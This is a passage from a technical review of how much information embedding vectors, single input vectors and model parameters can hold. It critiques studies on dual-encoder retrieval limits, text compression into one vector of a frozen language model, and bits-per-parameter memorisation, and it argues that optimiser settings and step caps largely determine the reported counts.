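Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment for up to 240 documents, with 100,000 steps of Adam per run. With InfoNCE, their results were consistent with the original ones. They then replaced InfoNCE with the sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. The smallest dimension that worked was close to 5 and hardly depended on the number of documents, whereas Weller and colleagues had needed 29 dimensions for 240 documents. Five is the minimum here because Bangachev and colleagues used the same cut-off, zero, for all queries.

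Bangachev and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Under InfoNCE the two relevant documents compete, so the loss can penalise a correct solution in which one outscores the other. Multiplying the scores in such a solution by a larger and larger constant makes the loss grow without limit. But a total sigmoid loss below log 2 guarantees that every answer is right.

Wang and colleagues fixed each query vector as the average of its two document vectors and optimised only the document vectors. With a hinge loss and at most 1,000 steps of Adam, this search fitted far more documents than the cubic curve predicts, and the dimension it needed grew only logarithmically with the number of documents. Any solution of this kind also solves the free problem, where the query vectors are optimised too, with at most one extra dimension to bring the vectors to unit length. The free search had more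 solutions available and did worse, so it must have missed solutions that exist.

### Margin and precision

A weakness of the four-dimensional construction is the numerical precision it needs. Weller and colleagues object that such constructions need infinite precision in general and are therefore not feasible in practice. Finite precision is enough for any given number of documents, but the precision needed rises quickly with that number. If n documents are evenly spaced on the circle, neighbours are δ = 2π/n apart. The difference in score between relevant and irrelevant documents is smallest when exactly one document lies between the two relevant ones. That document scores (1 − cos δ)² less than they do, which is about δ⁴/4, or 390/n⁴. Doubling the number of documents makes this difference 16 times smaller.

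For 1,000 documents, δ is 0.00628 and the smallest difference is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The scores are about 1.5, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. That spacing is about 300 times the smallest difference, so 32-bit arithmetic cannot reliably separate the relevant documents from the one between them. 64-bit arithmetic, with a spacing of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, ranks the documents correctly.

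Limited numerical precision does not explain the result of the free search, though. The smallest difference is 0.025 with 11 documents and 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ with 100. Even the latter is larger than the maximum total rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, so the construction handles at least ten times as many documents as the search did in four dimensions.

Noise is a more serious problem than rounding. A network's output shifts a little when someone rewords a query, and a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ would not survive that. For practical purposes it matters more how many dimensions are needed for a given margin m, meaning half the gap between the lowest relevant score and the highest irrelevant one when all vectors have unit length. The revised paper by Weller and colleagues contains a theorem on this. Queries for different sets must be a certain distance apart, and only so many of them fit on a sphere, so

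d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents. This is a true lower bound on the dimension, but it is far from the cubic curve. For all pairs among 250 million documents and a margin of 0.08, it requires only 15 dimensions.

Even with unlimited dimensions, the margin for all sets of k documents cannot exceed about 1/(2√k). Bangachev and colleagues proved that a dimension of order k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. Dimension therefore limits robust retrieval, but for each k, a corpus a thousand times larger needs only a fixed number of extra dimensions. Wang and colleagues also found this upper limit on the margin in the ICML version of their paper.

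These results leave out the constants, but a variant of a random construction by Wang and colleagues gives explicit numbers. Each of the d entries of a document's vector is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flip, and the query for a pair of documents is the sum of their vectors. If every two different document vectors have an inner product strictly between −¼ and ¼, the two relevant documents score above ¾ and all others below ½. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of coin flips, two given vectors fail this condition with probability at most 2 exp(−d/32). Summing over all pairs shows that some choice of signs works for n documents whenever d ≥ 64 ln n. For 250 million documents, 1,238 dimensions are enough, with a margin of about 0.08 and one bit per entry of a document's vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the same argument works for 6 × 10²⁷ documents.

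| Dimensions | Documents for which every pair is retrievable | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most 6 | Proof |
| 4 | 10 | Free search with InfoNCE (Weller and colleagues) |
| 4 | At least 100, in 32-bit arithmetic | Construction on a circle |
| 4 | Any number, in exact arithmetic | Construction on a circle |
| 4,096 | 250 million | Extrapolation of the free search |
| 4,096 | At least 6 × 10²⁷, with a margin of about 0.08 | Random construction |

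In very low dimensions, the best margin is still unknown. For 1,000 documents in four dimensions, the theorem of Weller and colleagues allows a margin of up to 0.039, whereas the circle arrangement gives 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Some other arrangement may give a much larger margin.

Weller and colleagues suggest that InfoNCE needs more dimensions because it optimises for the widest possible margin. But their experiment required no margin, since a run counted as a success once every ranking was right. Bangachev and colleagues also found that the sigmoid loss gave consistently larger margins than InfoNCE in the dimensions they compared (6, 18 and 30).

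### Why trained retrieval models fail

Weller and colleagues also wrote a plain-language test called LIMIT. Its 50,000 short documents list what various people like, and each of its 1,000 queries, such as "Who likes quokkas?", has two right answers. The answers all come from a group of 46 documents, and nearly every pair in the group answers some query. The best embedding model tested, Promptriever, uses 4,096 dimensions, but its top 100 results contained only 18.9% of the right documents. BM25, an older method based on matching words, found 93.6%. Even when the collection contained only the 46 documents, Promptriever's top two results included just 54.3% of the right ones.

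Too few dimensions cannot explain that last result, because the free search had solved the problem for 46 documents in 12 dimensions. Weller and colleagues note this and suspect other weaknesses in the models. The best evidence that dimension matters in practice is that scores fell when they shortened the vectors. Promptriever's score fell from 54.3% to 6.1% when they cut its vectors from 4,096 numbers to 32. But Promptriever may spread its information over all 4,096 numbers, in which case this drop is weak evidence of what a model trained to use 32 could do.

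The team's training runs support this reading. A 32-dimensional version of another embedding model, trained on LIMIT's test queries, placed 85.5% of the right documents in its top two. Training on similar queries about other attributes hardly helped, and at best 2.8% of the right documents reached the top ten. The 32-dimensional vectors could represent most of the answers, but the model did not learn from other examples how to place documents for new queries.

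Later work has nevertheless treated the result as a limit of the vectors themselves. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (Killingback et al., 2026) cites it as suggesting "an inherent expressivity ceiling" tied to the embedding dimension, then measures how trained models' performance changes with dimension. Those measurements can help in choosing an embedding size, but they describe only what current training achieves. For pairs of documents, the ceiling in exact arithmetic exists only below four dimensions.

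## Storing a text in one input vector

A formula proves that the free search fell short for pairs of documents. Nobody has such a formula for how much text one vector can make a frozen language model write. The counting bound for Llama-3.1-8B, about 3,860 tokens, covers only arbitrary texts and is about twice the highest average any search has reached. The rest of the evidence comes from searches, and the best way to judge them is to see how much the token count changes when someone searches the same model in a different way.

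### The 2025 experiment

Kuratov and colleagues put one trainable vector m in front of a text of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, and adjusted it to minimise the cross-entropy

L(m) = −[log p(t₁ | m) + log p(t₂ | m, t₁) + … + log p(t_N | m, t₁, …, t_{N−1})].

Each text got its own vector, which started from random numbers. The optimiser was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01. A run ended when the model ranked the correct token first at every position in the text, or after 5,000 steps.

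The team reported three measures. Decoding capacity is the greatest text length at which the model gets more than 99% of the tokens right under teacher forcing. Token gain is how many more tokens the model gets right with the vector than without it. For example, a model that gets 300 tokens of a 1,000-token text right without the vector and 990 with it has a token gain of 690. Information gain is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the text's cross-entropy.

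The experiments tested decoding capacity at 16 lengths from 64 to 3,072 tokens, with 50 texts at each length. The texts came from PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg, and from fan fiction published after October 2024, which the models could not have seen in training. Another set consisted of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The models included Meta's Llama 3 family and the older Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023.

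| Model | Decoding capacity, books | Decoding capacity, random words | Information gain, books (bits) | Information gain, random words (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Results on fan fiction were almost the same as on books, so the models were probably not relying on memorised text from the books. Random words are harder to predict, so fewer of them fit in the vector, but for the Llama models the information gain hardly changed. Kuratov and colleagues concluded from this that each model has a roughly fixed capacity in bits. If a text's total cross-entropy is below that capacity, the model can reproduce the text exactly. For a longer text, the vector reduces the cross-entropy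 by about that many bits.

The experiment by Kuratov and colleagues shows that vectors exist with which Llama-3.1-8B predicts over 99% of a 1,568-token text correctly under teacher forcing. The paper's subtitle promises to explore the "limits" of a vector's capacity, but this result does not establish any. The next length tried was 2,048 tokens, so the same search might have succeeded at 1,900. The failure at 2,048 shows that 5,000 steps of AdamW at one learning rate did not find a suitable vector, not that none exists. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used the same optimiser settings and the same cap on a related task in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*. They write that 5,000 steps are often too few for convergence and that they did not have the resources to run more.

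In the 2025 paper, Llama-3.2-1B stored 7,168 tokens when given 16 vectors instead of one. That is 448 tokens per vector, compared with 512 for a single vector. Kuratov and colleagues leave open whether the model or the optimisation caused the drop. They extrapolate that 128 vectors would hold all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, on Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate assumes that optimising 128 vectors works about as well as optimising a few.

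### How 99% right can mean almost nothing right

Kuratov and colleagues write that one vector can guide Llama-3.1-8B to generate up to 1,568 tokens "exactly", but their criterion allows 15 wrong tokens in a text of that length. Any one of these errors can make greedy decoding diverge from the original text.

By a simple estimate, a vector with 99% accuracy under teacher forcing would reproduce about 6% of a 1,568-token text under greedy decoding. If the model makes errors at random at 1% of positions, greedy decoding would produce 99 correct tokens on average before the first error. After that, the model continues from a text that differs from the target, and matches become rare.

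The actual errors in the runs by Tarasov and colleagues were in a worse place, because the model usually got the first two tokens wrong. This is probably because the loss gives every position the same weight, so the search can lower the total loss by getting two difficult tokens at the start wrong if that improves the predictions of hundreds of others. The first token is difficult because no earlier text helps predict it. Tripling the weight of the first two tokens helped only a little. Llama-3.2-1B then got the first token right in all 50 texts but still got the second one wrong in all 50, and greedy decoding reproduced 0.5% of the tokens.

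Runs with similar teacher-forced accuracy can differ greatly in what the model writes. Tarasov and colleagues report three sets of runs with 1,568 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. Teacher-forced accuracy was 99.1%, 99.7% and 99.96%, while greedy accuracy was 0.4%, 1.3% and 40%. In the last set, the standard deviation between texts was 49 percentage points, about the maximum possible with an average of 40%, so the model must have reproduced almost every text either nearly completely or hardly at all.

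### Demanding a perfect text

To avoid this problem, Tarasov and colleagues required 100% accuracy and built up the text gradually.

1. They optimised the vector until the model ranked the first token of the text first.
2. They added the next token to the target and continued from the vector they already had, until the model got every token right again.
3. They repeated this until a new token took more than 1,000 steps or the whole text had taken 10,000.

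The result for each text is the length of the longest opening passage that the model got entirely right. Over 50 texts from PG-19, this length averaged 1,438 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 430 for Pythia-1.4B.

In theory, perfect accuracy under teacher forcing guarantees perfect greedy decoding, because a model that gets each token right has the correct context for the next one. The paper's main comparison accordingly lists 100% for both tests, but an appendix reports greedy accuracy of only 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5% for Pythia-1.4B.

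The cause is rounding. The search stopped as soon as the right token's score was barely above the next highest. The software that computes attention adds numbers in an order that depends on the input's length, so the scores differ very slightly between checking a whole text at once and generating it token by token. This difference is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied, and one early swap ruins the rest of the text. Tarasov and colleagues recovered most of the lost tokens by generating with inputs of constant length.

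They also tried requiring the right token to win by a margin. With a margin of 2 in the model's raw scores, greedy accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B rose to 97% and the average length fell to 1,251 tokens. With a margin of 1 and extra weight on tokens that had not yet reached it, greedy accuracy was 100% and the average length was 700 tokens. The same model therefore stores 1,438 or 700 tokens depending on the criterion, and both counts also depend on the search.

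### One frozen model, many counts

The team first varied the learning rate using ten texts per model. The table gives the average number of tokens stored perfectly under teacher forcing. Gemma-3-4B is a Google model.

| Learning rate | Pythia-1.4B | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 188 | 1,298 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1,064 | 370 | 287 |
| 0.5 | 544 | 934 | 541 | 499 |
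| 1.0 | 558 | 1,286 | 503 | 558 |

Changing the learning rate tripled the count for Pythia-1.4B, from 188 to 558. The rate of 0.01 that Kuratov and colleagues used for all their models was the best one tested here for Llama-3.1-8B but the worst for Pythia-1.4B. Part of the explanation may be how far the vector moves. AdamW changes each number in the vector by roughly the learning rate at every step, however steep the loss is, so a low rate keeps the vector close to its random start. On Pythia-1.4B, the vector travelled a total distance of 83 at a rate of 0.01 and 11,381 at 1.0.

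The low-dimensional reparametrisation described in the opening section, which leaves the set of possible vectors unchanged, made a similar difference. On 50 texts it raised the average from 335 to 957 tokens for SmolLM2-1.7B and from 214 to 697 for Gemma-3-4B. The gains were smaller for Pythia-1.4B (430 to 500) and Llama-3.1-8B (1,438 to 1,697). A higher learning rate might have produced some of Gemma's gain without the reparametrisation, because the plain search used a rate of 0.1 here and did much better at 1.0 in the table above. The reparametrised search was also sensitive to the learning rate. At 0.01 it averaged only 234 tokens on Gemma, so anyone who tried only that rate would have concluded that the reparametrisation did not help.

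Tarasov and colleagues also tried adding a loss term that keeps the model's activity in its early layers close to its activity on ordinary text. With this term and no reparametrisation, the number of tokens stored in one vector rose from 1,438 to 1,795 for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 335 to 243 for SmolLM2-1.7B.

Each of these counts for a given model is a lower bound on the same capacity, so only the highest matters for estimating it. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the highest is 957 tokens.

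A faster variant of the plain search did even worse on SmolLM2-1.7B. It doubled the target length after every success and, after the first failure, searched for the exact limit between the last success and that failure. Three versions of this variant stopped at 241, 262 and 273 tokens on average, whereas adding one token at a time had reached 334 and adding 32 at a time reached 367.

Counts from different tables in the paper are not always comparable. The learning-rate table covers ten texts, and the reparametrisation results cover 50. For Pythia-1.4B at a learning rate of 0.5, the plain search averaged 544 tokens on the ten texts and 430 on the 50. Individual texts varied by only about 60 tokens around these averages, so the choice of texts explains little of the gap, and some other setting probably differed too. Each comparison above uses a single set of runs, except the one for Gemma at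 a rate of 0.01.

### Signs that the budget decided the count

Tarasov and colleagues introduced their method because the older one left it unclear whether the remaining errors came from the optimiser or from a fundamental limit. Perfect reconstruction makes success easier to recognise, but failure is still just as hard to interpret, and many runs appear to have failed because they reached the step limit.

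On SmolLM2-1.7B, the search took an average of 8,825 steps to reach the last token it stored when adding one token at a time, and 9,151, 9,333 and 8,871 steps when adding two, four and eight. The cap was 10,000 steps, and these averages exclude the steps spent on the final, unsuccessful extension. With one token at a time, that extension could take up to 1,000 more steps, so a typical run must have ended at or near the cap.

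The evidence is stronger for Llama-3.1-8B. In a repeat of the standard search, its runs took 9,981 steps and stored 1,424 tokens on average. Nearly all of them must have stopped because they reached the cap of 10,000 steps for the whole text. They added a token every seven steps on average, while the rules allowed 1,000 steps for each. The count of about 1,400 therefore measures how much text the search could process in 10,000 steps. Pythia-1.4B used 7,113 steps on average, so many of its runs must have ended because the search could not add a token within 1,000 steps.

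These results also bear on the claim that each model has a fixed capacity in bits. Tarasov and colleagues compared the steps needed to add each token with the token's surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives the token without the vector. More surprising tokens tended to take more steps in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.59. If every bit takes steps to store, a cap on steps will also produce a roughly constant number of bits per model, whatever the text. The constant information gain in the 2025 experiment could therefore reflect either a limit on storage or the cap of 5,000 steps. This inference combines two papers, and the 2025 search optimised all tokens together, so its step counts may have behaved differently. Repeating the 2025 experiment with several step caps would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a true storage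 limit would not change as the cap rose.

Some evidence suggests that the searches were approaching a limit. Tarasov and colleagues took a two-dimensional slice through the space of vectors, along the path of the search, and measured what share of it gave over 90% accuracy. That share shrank about a hundredfold between the start and the end of a run. But the slice covers only the area around one path, so the shrinkage is little evidence about solutions elsewhere. They also found that runs with different learning rates reached equally good vectors for the same text, and that these vectors were farther from one another than from their common starting point.

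### Changing the loss but not the test

An experiment in one of the paper's appendices isolates the effect of the search. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities. Tarasov and colleagues divided all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before computing the loss. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so if the right token ranks first at one temperature, it ranks first at all of them. The set of successful vectors is therefore the same for every T, and any change in the count must come from the search.

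| T | Pythia-1.4B, tokens | Pythia-1.4B, information gain (bits) | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 582 | 966 | 1,557 |
| 0.25 | 670 | 1,346 | 1,574 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 1,669 | 1,519 |
| 0.75 | 505 | 1,771 | 1,509 |
| 1.0 (standard loss) | 421 | 1,622 | 1,424 |
| 1.5 | 274 | 1,120 | 1,267 |
| 2.0 | 169 | 714 | 1,118 |

For Pythia-1.4B, the count varied by a factor of four, and the standard loss reached only 63% of the best result. The count varied much less for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the temperature also changes the size of the gradients, so the team repeated the runs with the loss multiplied by T² to compensate. The results were almost the same, so differences in step size alone do not explain the effect.

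The two measures of capacity peak at different temperatures, so how much fits depends on the unit, even for one model and one search. At T = 0.1, Pythia-1.4B stored 582 tokens but gained only 966 bits, fewer than it gained with 421 tokens at T = 1. A low temperature exaggerates small differences between logits, so the loss is close to its minimum once the right token's logit is slightly higher than the others. The model then ranks that token first without giving it a high probability, which raises the token count but adds few bits.

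The same appendix includes the paper's only direct test of a larger step budget. For Pythia-1.4B at the three lowest temperatures, Tarasov and colleagues raised the caps fivefold, to 50,000 steps per text and 5,000 per token. The averages rose from 582 to 654, from 670 to 768, and from 600 to 664. The runs at T = 0.1 and 0.25 still used over 45,000 steps, so the team describes them as limited by the budget.

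Raising the caps fivefold added only 11 to 15% more tokens. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.25 under the original caps added 59%, and the runs took about 40% more steps (9,943 on average instead of 7,113). For this model, a researcher with limited computing time would have learned more by changing the search settings than by running the search for longer. A small gain from extra steps is therefore poor evidence of a limit, since a different loss or learning rate may still raise the count a great deal. Nobody has published the corresponding test for Llama-3.1-8B, whose runs were the closest to the cap.

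### A shortened model that stores more

Tarasov and colleagues also tested how the number of stored tokens depends on the size of the frozen model. They kept only the first few layers of a model, briefly trained the shortened model on ordinary web text to repair the damage, froze it, and ran the plain search at a learning rate of 0.1. They report that within every model family the number of stored tokens "rises with retained depth", and conclude that a model's depth and width limit how much one vector can hold.

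SmolLM2-1.7B does not fit this description. It stored 50 tokens with 1 layer, 241 with 2, 404 with 4 and 455 with 8, but only 335 with all 24. When the team kept layers from both ends of the network, the count peaked earlier, at 453 tokens with 4 layers, then fell to 429 with 8 and 335 with 16.

The full model stored 335 tokens at a learning rate of 0.1, but it reached 455 at a rate of 0.5 and 957 with the reparametrisation. Since 335 tokens was far below its capacity, the comparison with the shortened model mainly shows which of the two was easier to search at a rate of 0.1. The search may be easier in the shortened model because gradients pass through fewer layers. The shortened model might also have a larger capacity, since the repair training gives it different weights.

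In the other four families the count rose at every step, often by a lot, as from 97 tokens with one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 1,438 with all 32. Depth probably helps there, at least for this search. The claim about size has weaker support. Tarasov and colleagues compare Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B at equal depth, but the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B stored more than SmolLM3-3B at every depth and more than Qwen3-4B at three depths out of four. Someone would have to tune the search separately for each shortened model to show that any of these differences lies in what the models can hold.

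### Do newer models hold more than older ones?

Kuratov and colleagues found that models with roughly a billion parameters differed widely in how many tokens they could store. The older OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B stored 128 and 160 tokens, OLMo-1B stored 384, and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Mamba-1.4B each stored 512. The team defined a model's "capacity utilization" as its token gain divided by the counting bound. They attributed the differences to the quality of pre-training and suggested that this ratio could show how well trained a model is.

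All these runs used a learning rate of 0.01, which the later sweep found to be the worst of four for Pythia-1.4B. At that rate, Tarasov and colleagues got 188 tokens, close to the original 160. With other settings they got far more, even by the 2025 criterion. When they optimised a vector for 512 tokens at once, Pythia-1.4B averaged 99.7% accuracy under teacher forcing. The decoding capacity reported for Llama-3.2-1B is also 512 tokens. Another set of their runs on Pythia-1.4B reached only 98.5% at 256 tokens, so this result also depends heavily on the settings.

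Under the stricter test of perfect accuracy, Pythia-1.4B reached 558 tokens at its best learning rate, compared with 402 for Llama-3.2-1B at a rate of 0.1. The comparison is not fair, since Llama-3.2-1B might also do better at another rate. Pythia's tokens also tend to be shorter, because it has a smaller vocabulary. Measured in bits, the newer Llama-3.2-1B is still ahead, with a gain of 2,120 bits in the 2025 search. The best average for Pythia-1.4B on books is 1,874 bits, obtained with the reparametrisation. Llama-3.2-1B's gain was 2.7 times Pythia-1.4B's in the original comparison, and is 1.13 times with these results.

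Neither paper draws this conclusion, which requires combining experiments with different step caps and criteria. Still, the original comparison of these two models seems unsound, because most of the gap between them came from a learning rate that suited only one of them. Nobody has rerun OPT-1.3B or OLMo-1B with better settings, so the wider claim about older and newer models is unsupported for now, though it could still be true.

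The trend across model sizes also depends on the learning rate, and each team used a single rate for the whole Pythia family. Kuratov and colleagues found 80, 96, 160 and 128 tokens for models with 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The vectors grow faster than these counts, so utilisation falls with size, and they suggested that the larger Pythia models may be under-trained. At a learning rate of 0.5, Tarasov and colleagues found that the count rose steeply across the three smallest models, from 11 to 102 to 544 tokens. The high rate evidently suits the smallest model badly, since the lower rate had reached 80 tokens with it.

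### Two further searches

In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) came close to claiming a limit that others had already exceeded. They optimised one vector per text for at most 3,000 steps, stopping early if the model reproduced the text exactly. The texts were 20 passages from a technical blog post, averaging 213 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all 20, taking 708 steps on average. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced one, and almost all its runs reached the cap, with an average of 2,988 steps. Sastre and Rosá conclude that reconstruction works "with models of at least 8B parameters" and that smaller models have more difficulty with long texts.

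Llama-3.2-1B can store much longer texts. The two larger studies reached 512 tokens at 99% accuracy and 402 at 100%. The search is a more likely cause of the failure than the difficulty of the text. Sastre and Rosá raised the learning rate to 5.0 for the 8B model because this gave better results, while the smaller models shared a schedule that rose from 0.2 to 1.0. A technical blog post may be harder to predict than a novel, but probably not by enough to explain the failure. A 213-token passage would have to carry 7 bits per token to match the information gain of 1,500 bits for the 402 tokens, whereas ordinary book text averages about 4 bits per token under SmolLM2-1.7B.

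Mezentsev and Oseledets asked whether a frozen model can produce a whole text in a single pass, without reading its own earlier tokens. They optimised two vectors, e and m, so that the model would predict all N tokens of a text when given e followed by N − 1 copies of m. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of natural text this way with 99% accuracy.

Their results show that random restarts can greatly affect measured accuracy. In one test, 256 texts shared the same m and each had its own e. The average accuracy over ten random starts was 83%, but taking the best start for each text gave almost 100%. With one start per text, sharing m would have seemed to reduce accuracy considerably, although solutions with almost no reduction existed.

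They also tried giving the model N copies of a single vector. Accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B was 100% for one token, 45% for two, 17% for four and 1% for 256. This failure does reflect a true limit, because every position receives the same vector. Attention takes a weighted average of what the positions contain, and an average of identical things is the same whatever the weights. In Llama models, token order affects only those weights. Apart from rounding, the model must therefore make the same prediction at every position, so no vector can reproduce a text that contains two different tokens.

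The same argument gives a lower bound of 25% on the achievable accuracy. A vector can always make the model produce the first token of the text, so copies of that vector get at least one token in four right. The search averaged 17%, below this bound.

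## Counting stored bits by training on random data

The counts for a single vector were hard to compare because some texts are more predictable than others and each study used its own test of success. To measure how much a model's parameters can hold, researchers avoid both problems by training the model on random data and counting the bits it stores. This comes closer to measuring capacity than any other experiment, although the result still depends on how long the model is trained.

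### From probabilities to bits

A token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048 has log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of entropy, so a sequence of 64 independent draws has 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Without information about the particular sequence, no method can describe it in fewer bits on average.

Training a model on a random sequence may let us describe the sequence in fewer bits. The codelength of a sequence x is the number of bits needed to describe x with the model's help. It equals −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use these probabilities to compress x to about this length.

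1. The coder takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability.
2. It keeps the share of the actual first token and divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, using the model's next set of probabilities.
3. After the last token, an interval of width p(x) remains, and the coder sends a binary fraction that lies inside it.

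Specifying an interval of width 1/8 takes about 3 binary digits, and one of width 2^−k takes about k. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the tokens. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the codelength is the cross-entropy loss of the whole sequence in bits, and experimenters can measure it without running a coder.

The memorised bits are the entropy minus the codelength:

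memorised bits = 704 − (−log₂ p(x)) = 704 + log₂ p(x).

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/2,048 has memorised nothing. If it instead gives each correct token a probability of 1/64, the codelength falls from 64 × 11 = 704 bits to 64 × 6 = 384 bits, so the model has memorised 320 bits. Greedy decoding might still not reproduce a single token of that sequence, so a pass-or-fail test could miss all 320 bits.

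Even with perfect recall, the measured memorisation per sequence is slightly below 704 bits. Suppose a model has learned 16,384 sequences and is given one of them to predict. Nothing indicates which sequence is coming, so the first token still takes about 11 bits to encode. About eight of the sequences begin with that token, so the second token takes about 3 more. If the model then gives each of the other 62 tokens a probability of 0.99, they take 0.9 bits in total. The codelength is 14.9 bits, so the measured memorisation is 704 − 14.9 = 689.1 bits.

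These bits must be in the model's parameters. The counting argument for parameters also covers partial storage, so a model with P parameters of b bits each can memorise at most Pb bits of a random dataset on average. The data must be random because, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*, a designer could build one fixed dataset into a model's architecture, and the model would then need no trainable parameters to reproduce it.

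Random data also leaves nothing to generalise. When a model gets better at predicting English, it may have stored the training sentences or learned the language, and the loss alone does not show which. One random sequence gives no information about another. A model could still save a few bits on a new sequence by luck, but the probability of saving k bits is at most 2^−k, because the probabilities it gives to all possible sequences add up to 1. A saving of 20 bits would happen less than once in a million sequences. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) checked this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using small trainable modules attached to frozen models. On 1,024 random sequences left out of training, they measured less than 0.25 memorised bits per sequence in every run.

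### Offering a model more than it can store

If a model memorises a random dataset completely, the size of that dataset is only a lower bound on the model's capacity. For example, a model with 100,000 parameters that could store 3.6 bits in each would have a capacity of 360,000 bits. Trained on 100 of the sequences above, it would memorise nearly all of their 70,400 bits, which would show only that it holds at least 0.7 bits per parameter. With 400 sequences, this lower bound would rise to about 2.8. With 1,000 sequences, which contain 704,000 bits, the model would memorise about 360,000 bits, and with 4,000 sequences it would still memorise about 360,000.

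A plateau like this is stronger evidence than a single success because the dataset no longer limits how much the model stores. It is also stronger than a single failure, which could come from an unlucky run. Each dataset is a new random draw, usually with a new random start for the model, so an unlucky run would be unlikely to end at the same total as all the others.

A plateau, like the constant information gain in the one-vector experiments, does not show whether the parameters are full or the training procedure has reached its limit. Telling the two apart requires varying training length as well as dataset size.

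### Invented biographies

To measure how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li put random facts into ordinary English sentences. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A six-sentence biography stated these facts, with each sentence built from one of 50 templates. The choice of templates and their order changed every time a person appeared in training, so the model saw the same facts in different words.

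The facts about one person, without the name, carry 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li count stored bits almost exactly as above, but only on the tokens that carry facts, since a phrase like "received mentorship and guidance" tells the reader nothing about the person. For N people,

stored bits = N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss) + N × (47.6 − fact loss),

where N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and the losses are average codelengths per person. Even a perfect model has a name loss of log₂ N, because it cannot know which person comes next. A million people therefore carry about 55 million bits, of which the names contribute 7 million.

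They trained models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. They showed each model every fact 1,000 times, which they call 1,000 exposures. They also varied the number of people in the dataset, and the best result at every model size was at least 2 bits per parameter. No model exceeded 2.3. Whenever the dataset contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned almost all of it. A model with about 30 million parameters could therefore learn the facts about the million people above nearly perfectly.

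With 100 exposures, the best results were only a little over 1 bit per parameter. Cutting training tenfold halved the measured storage of the same models on the same kind of data. The shorter training needs much less computation. One of the large runs with 1,000 exposures took 8.5 days on 64 graphics processors.

Short training also made some architectures look worse than others. With 1,000 exposures, models built like LLaMA and Mistral stored about as much as those built like GPT-2, except for small differences in the tiniest models. GPT-2 did as well without its MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. With 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, even after the learning rate was tuned, and removing its MLP layers cut its storage by a factor of more than 1.5. Allen-Zhu and Li changed LLaMA step by step back into GPT-2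 and traced most of its deficit to a more complicated type of MLP layer that is harder to train. These architectures mainly learn more slowly, but someone who ran only the shorter training could have concluded that they hold less.

The value of the shorter test depends on its purpose. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), deliberately uses 100 exposures to compare architectures. Many facts are rare in real training data, so knowing which architecture learns more from few exposures is useful.

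Other training data can reduce storage further. When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from useless text, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge, even though they were still trained on each useful fact 100 times. With 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than models given 100 exposures and no useless text. Putting a special token in front of every useful text, similar to the domain name of a web page, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. All these runs used the same architecture, so the differences came from training.

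Allen-Zhu and Li write that language models "can and only can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter". Their experiments support the claim that models can store this much. The main evidence that models can't store more is that none passed 2.3 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Without useless text in the training data, they compared two training lengths, and models stored twice as much after the longer one, so the comparison cannot show that storage has stopped growing at 1,000 exposures. They suggest that longer training may not help, but they did not test this.

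### Random tokens

Morris and colleagues trained on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, as in the example above, instead of English sentences. Their models were also of the GPT-2 type and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. For each model, they varied the number of training sequences and took the largest total of memorised bits as its capacity. Each run lasted a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, and they ran every combination of model and dataset size with five random seeds.

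As the datasets grew, the totals levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, whatever the model's size. The 2026 ICML version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate. Most runs used 16-bit arithmetic, which gave an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and 32-bit arithmetic raised this to 3.83.

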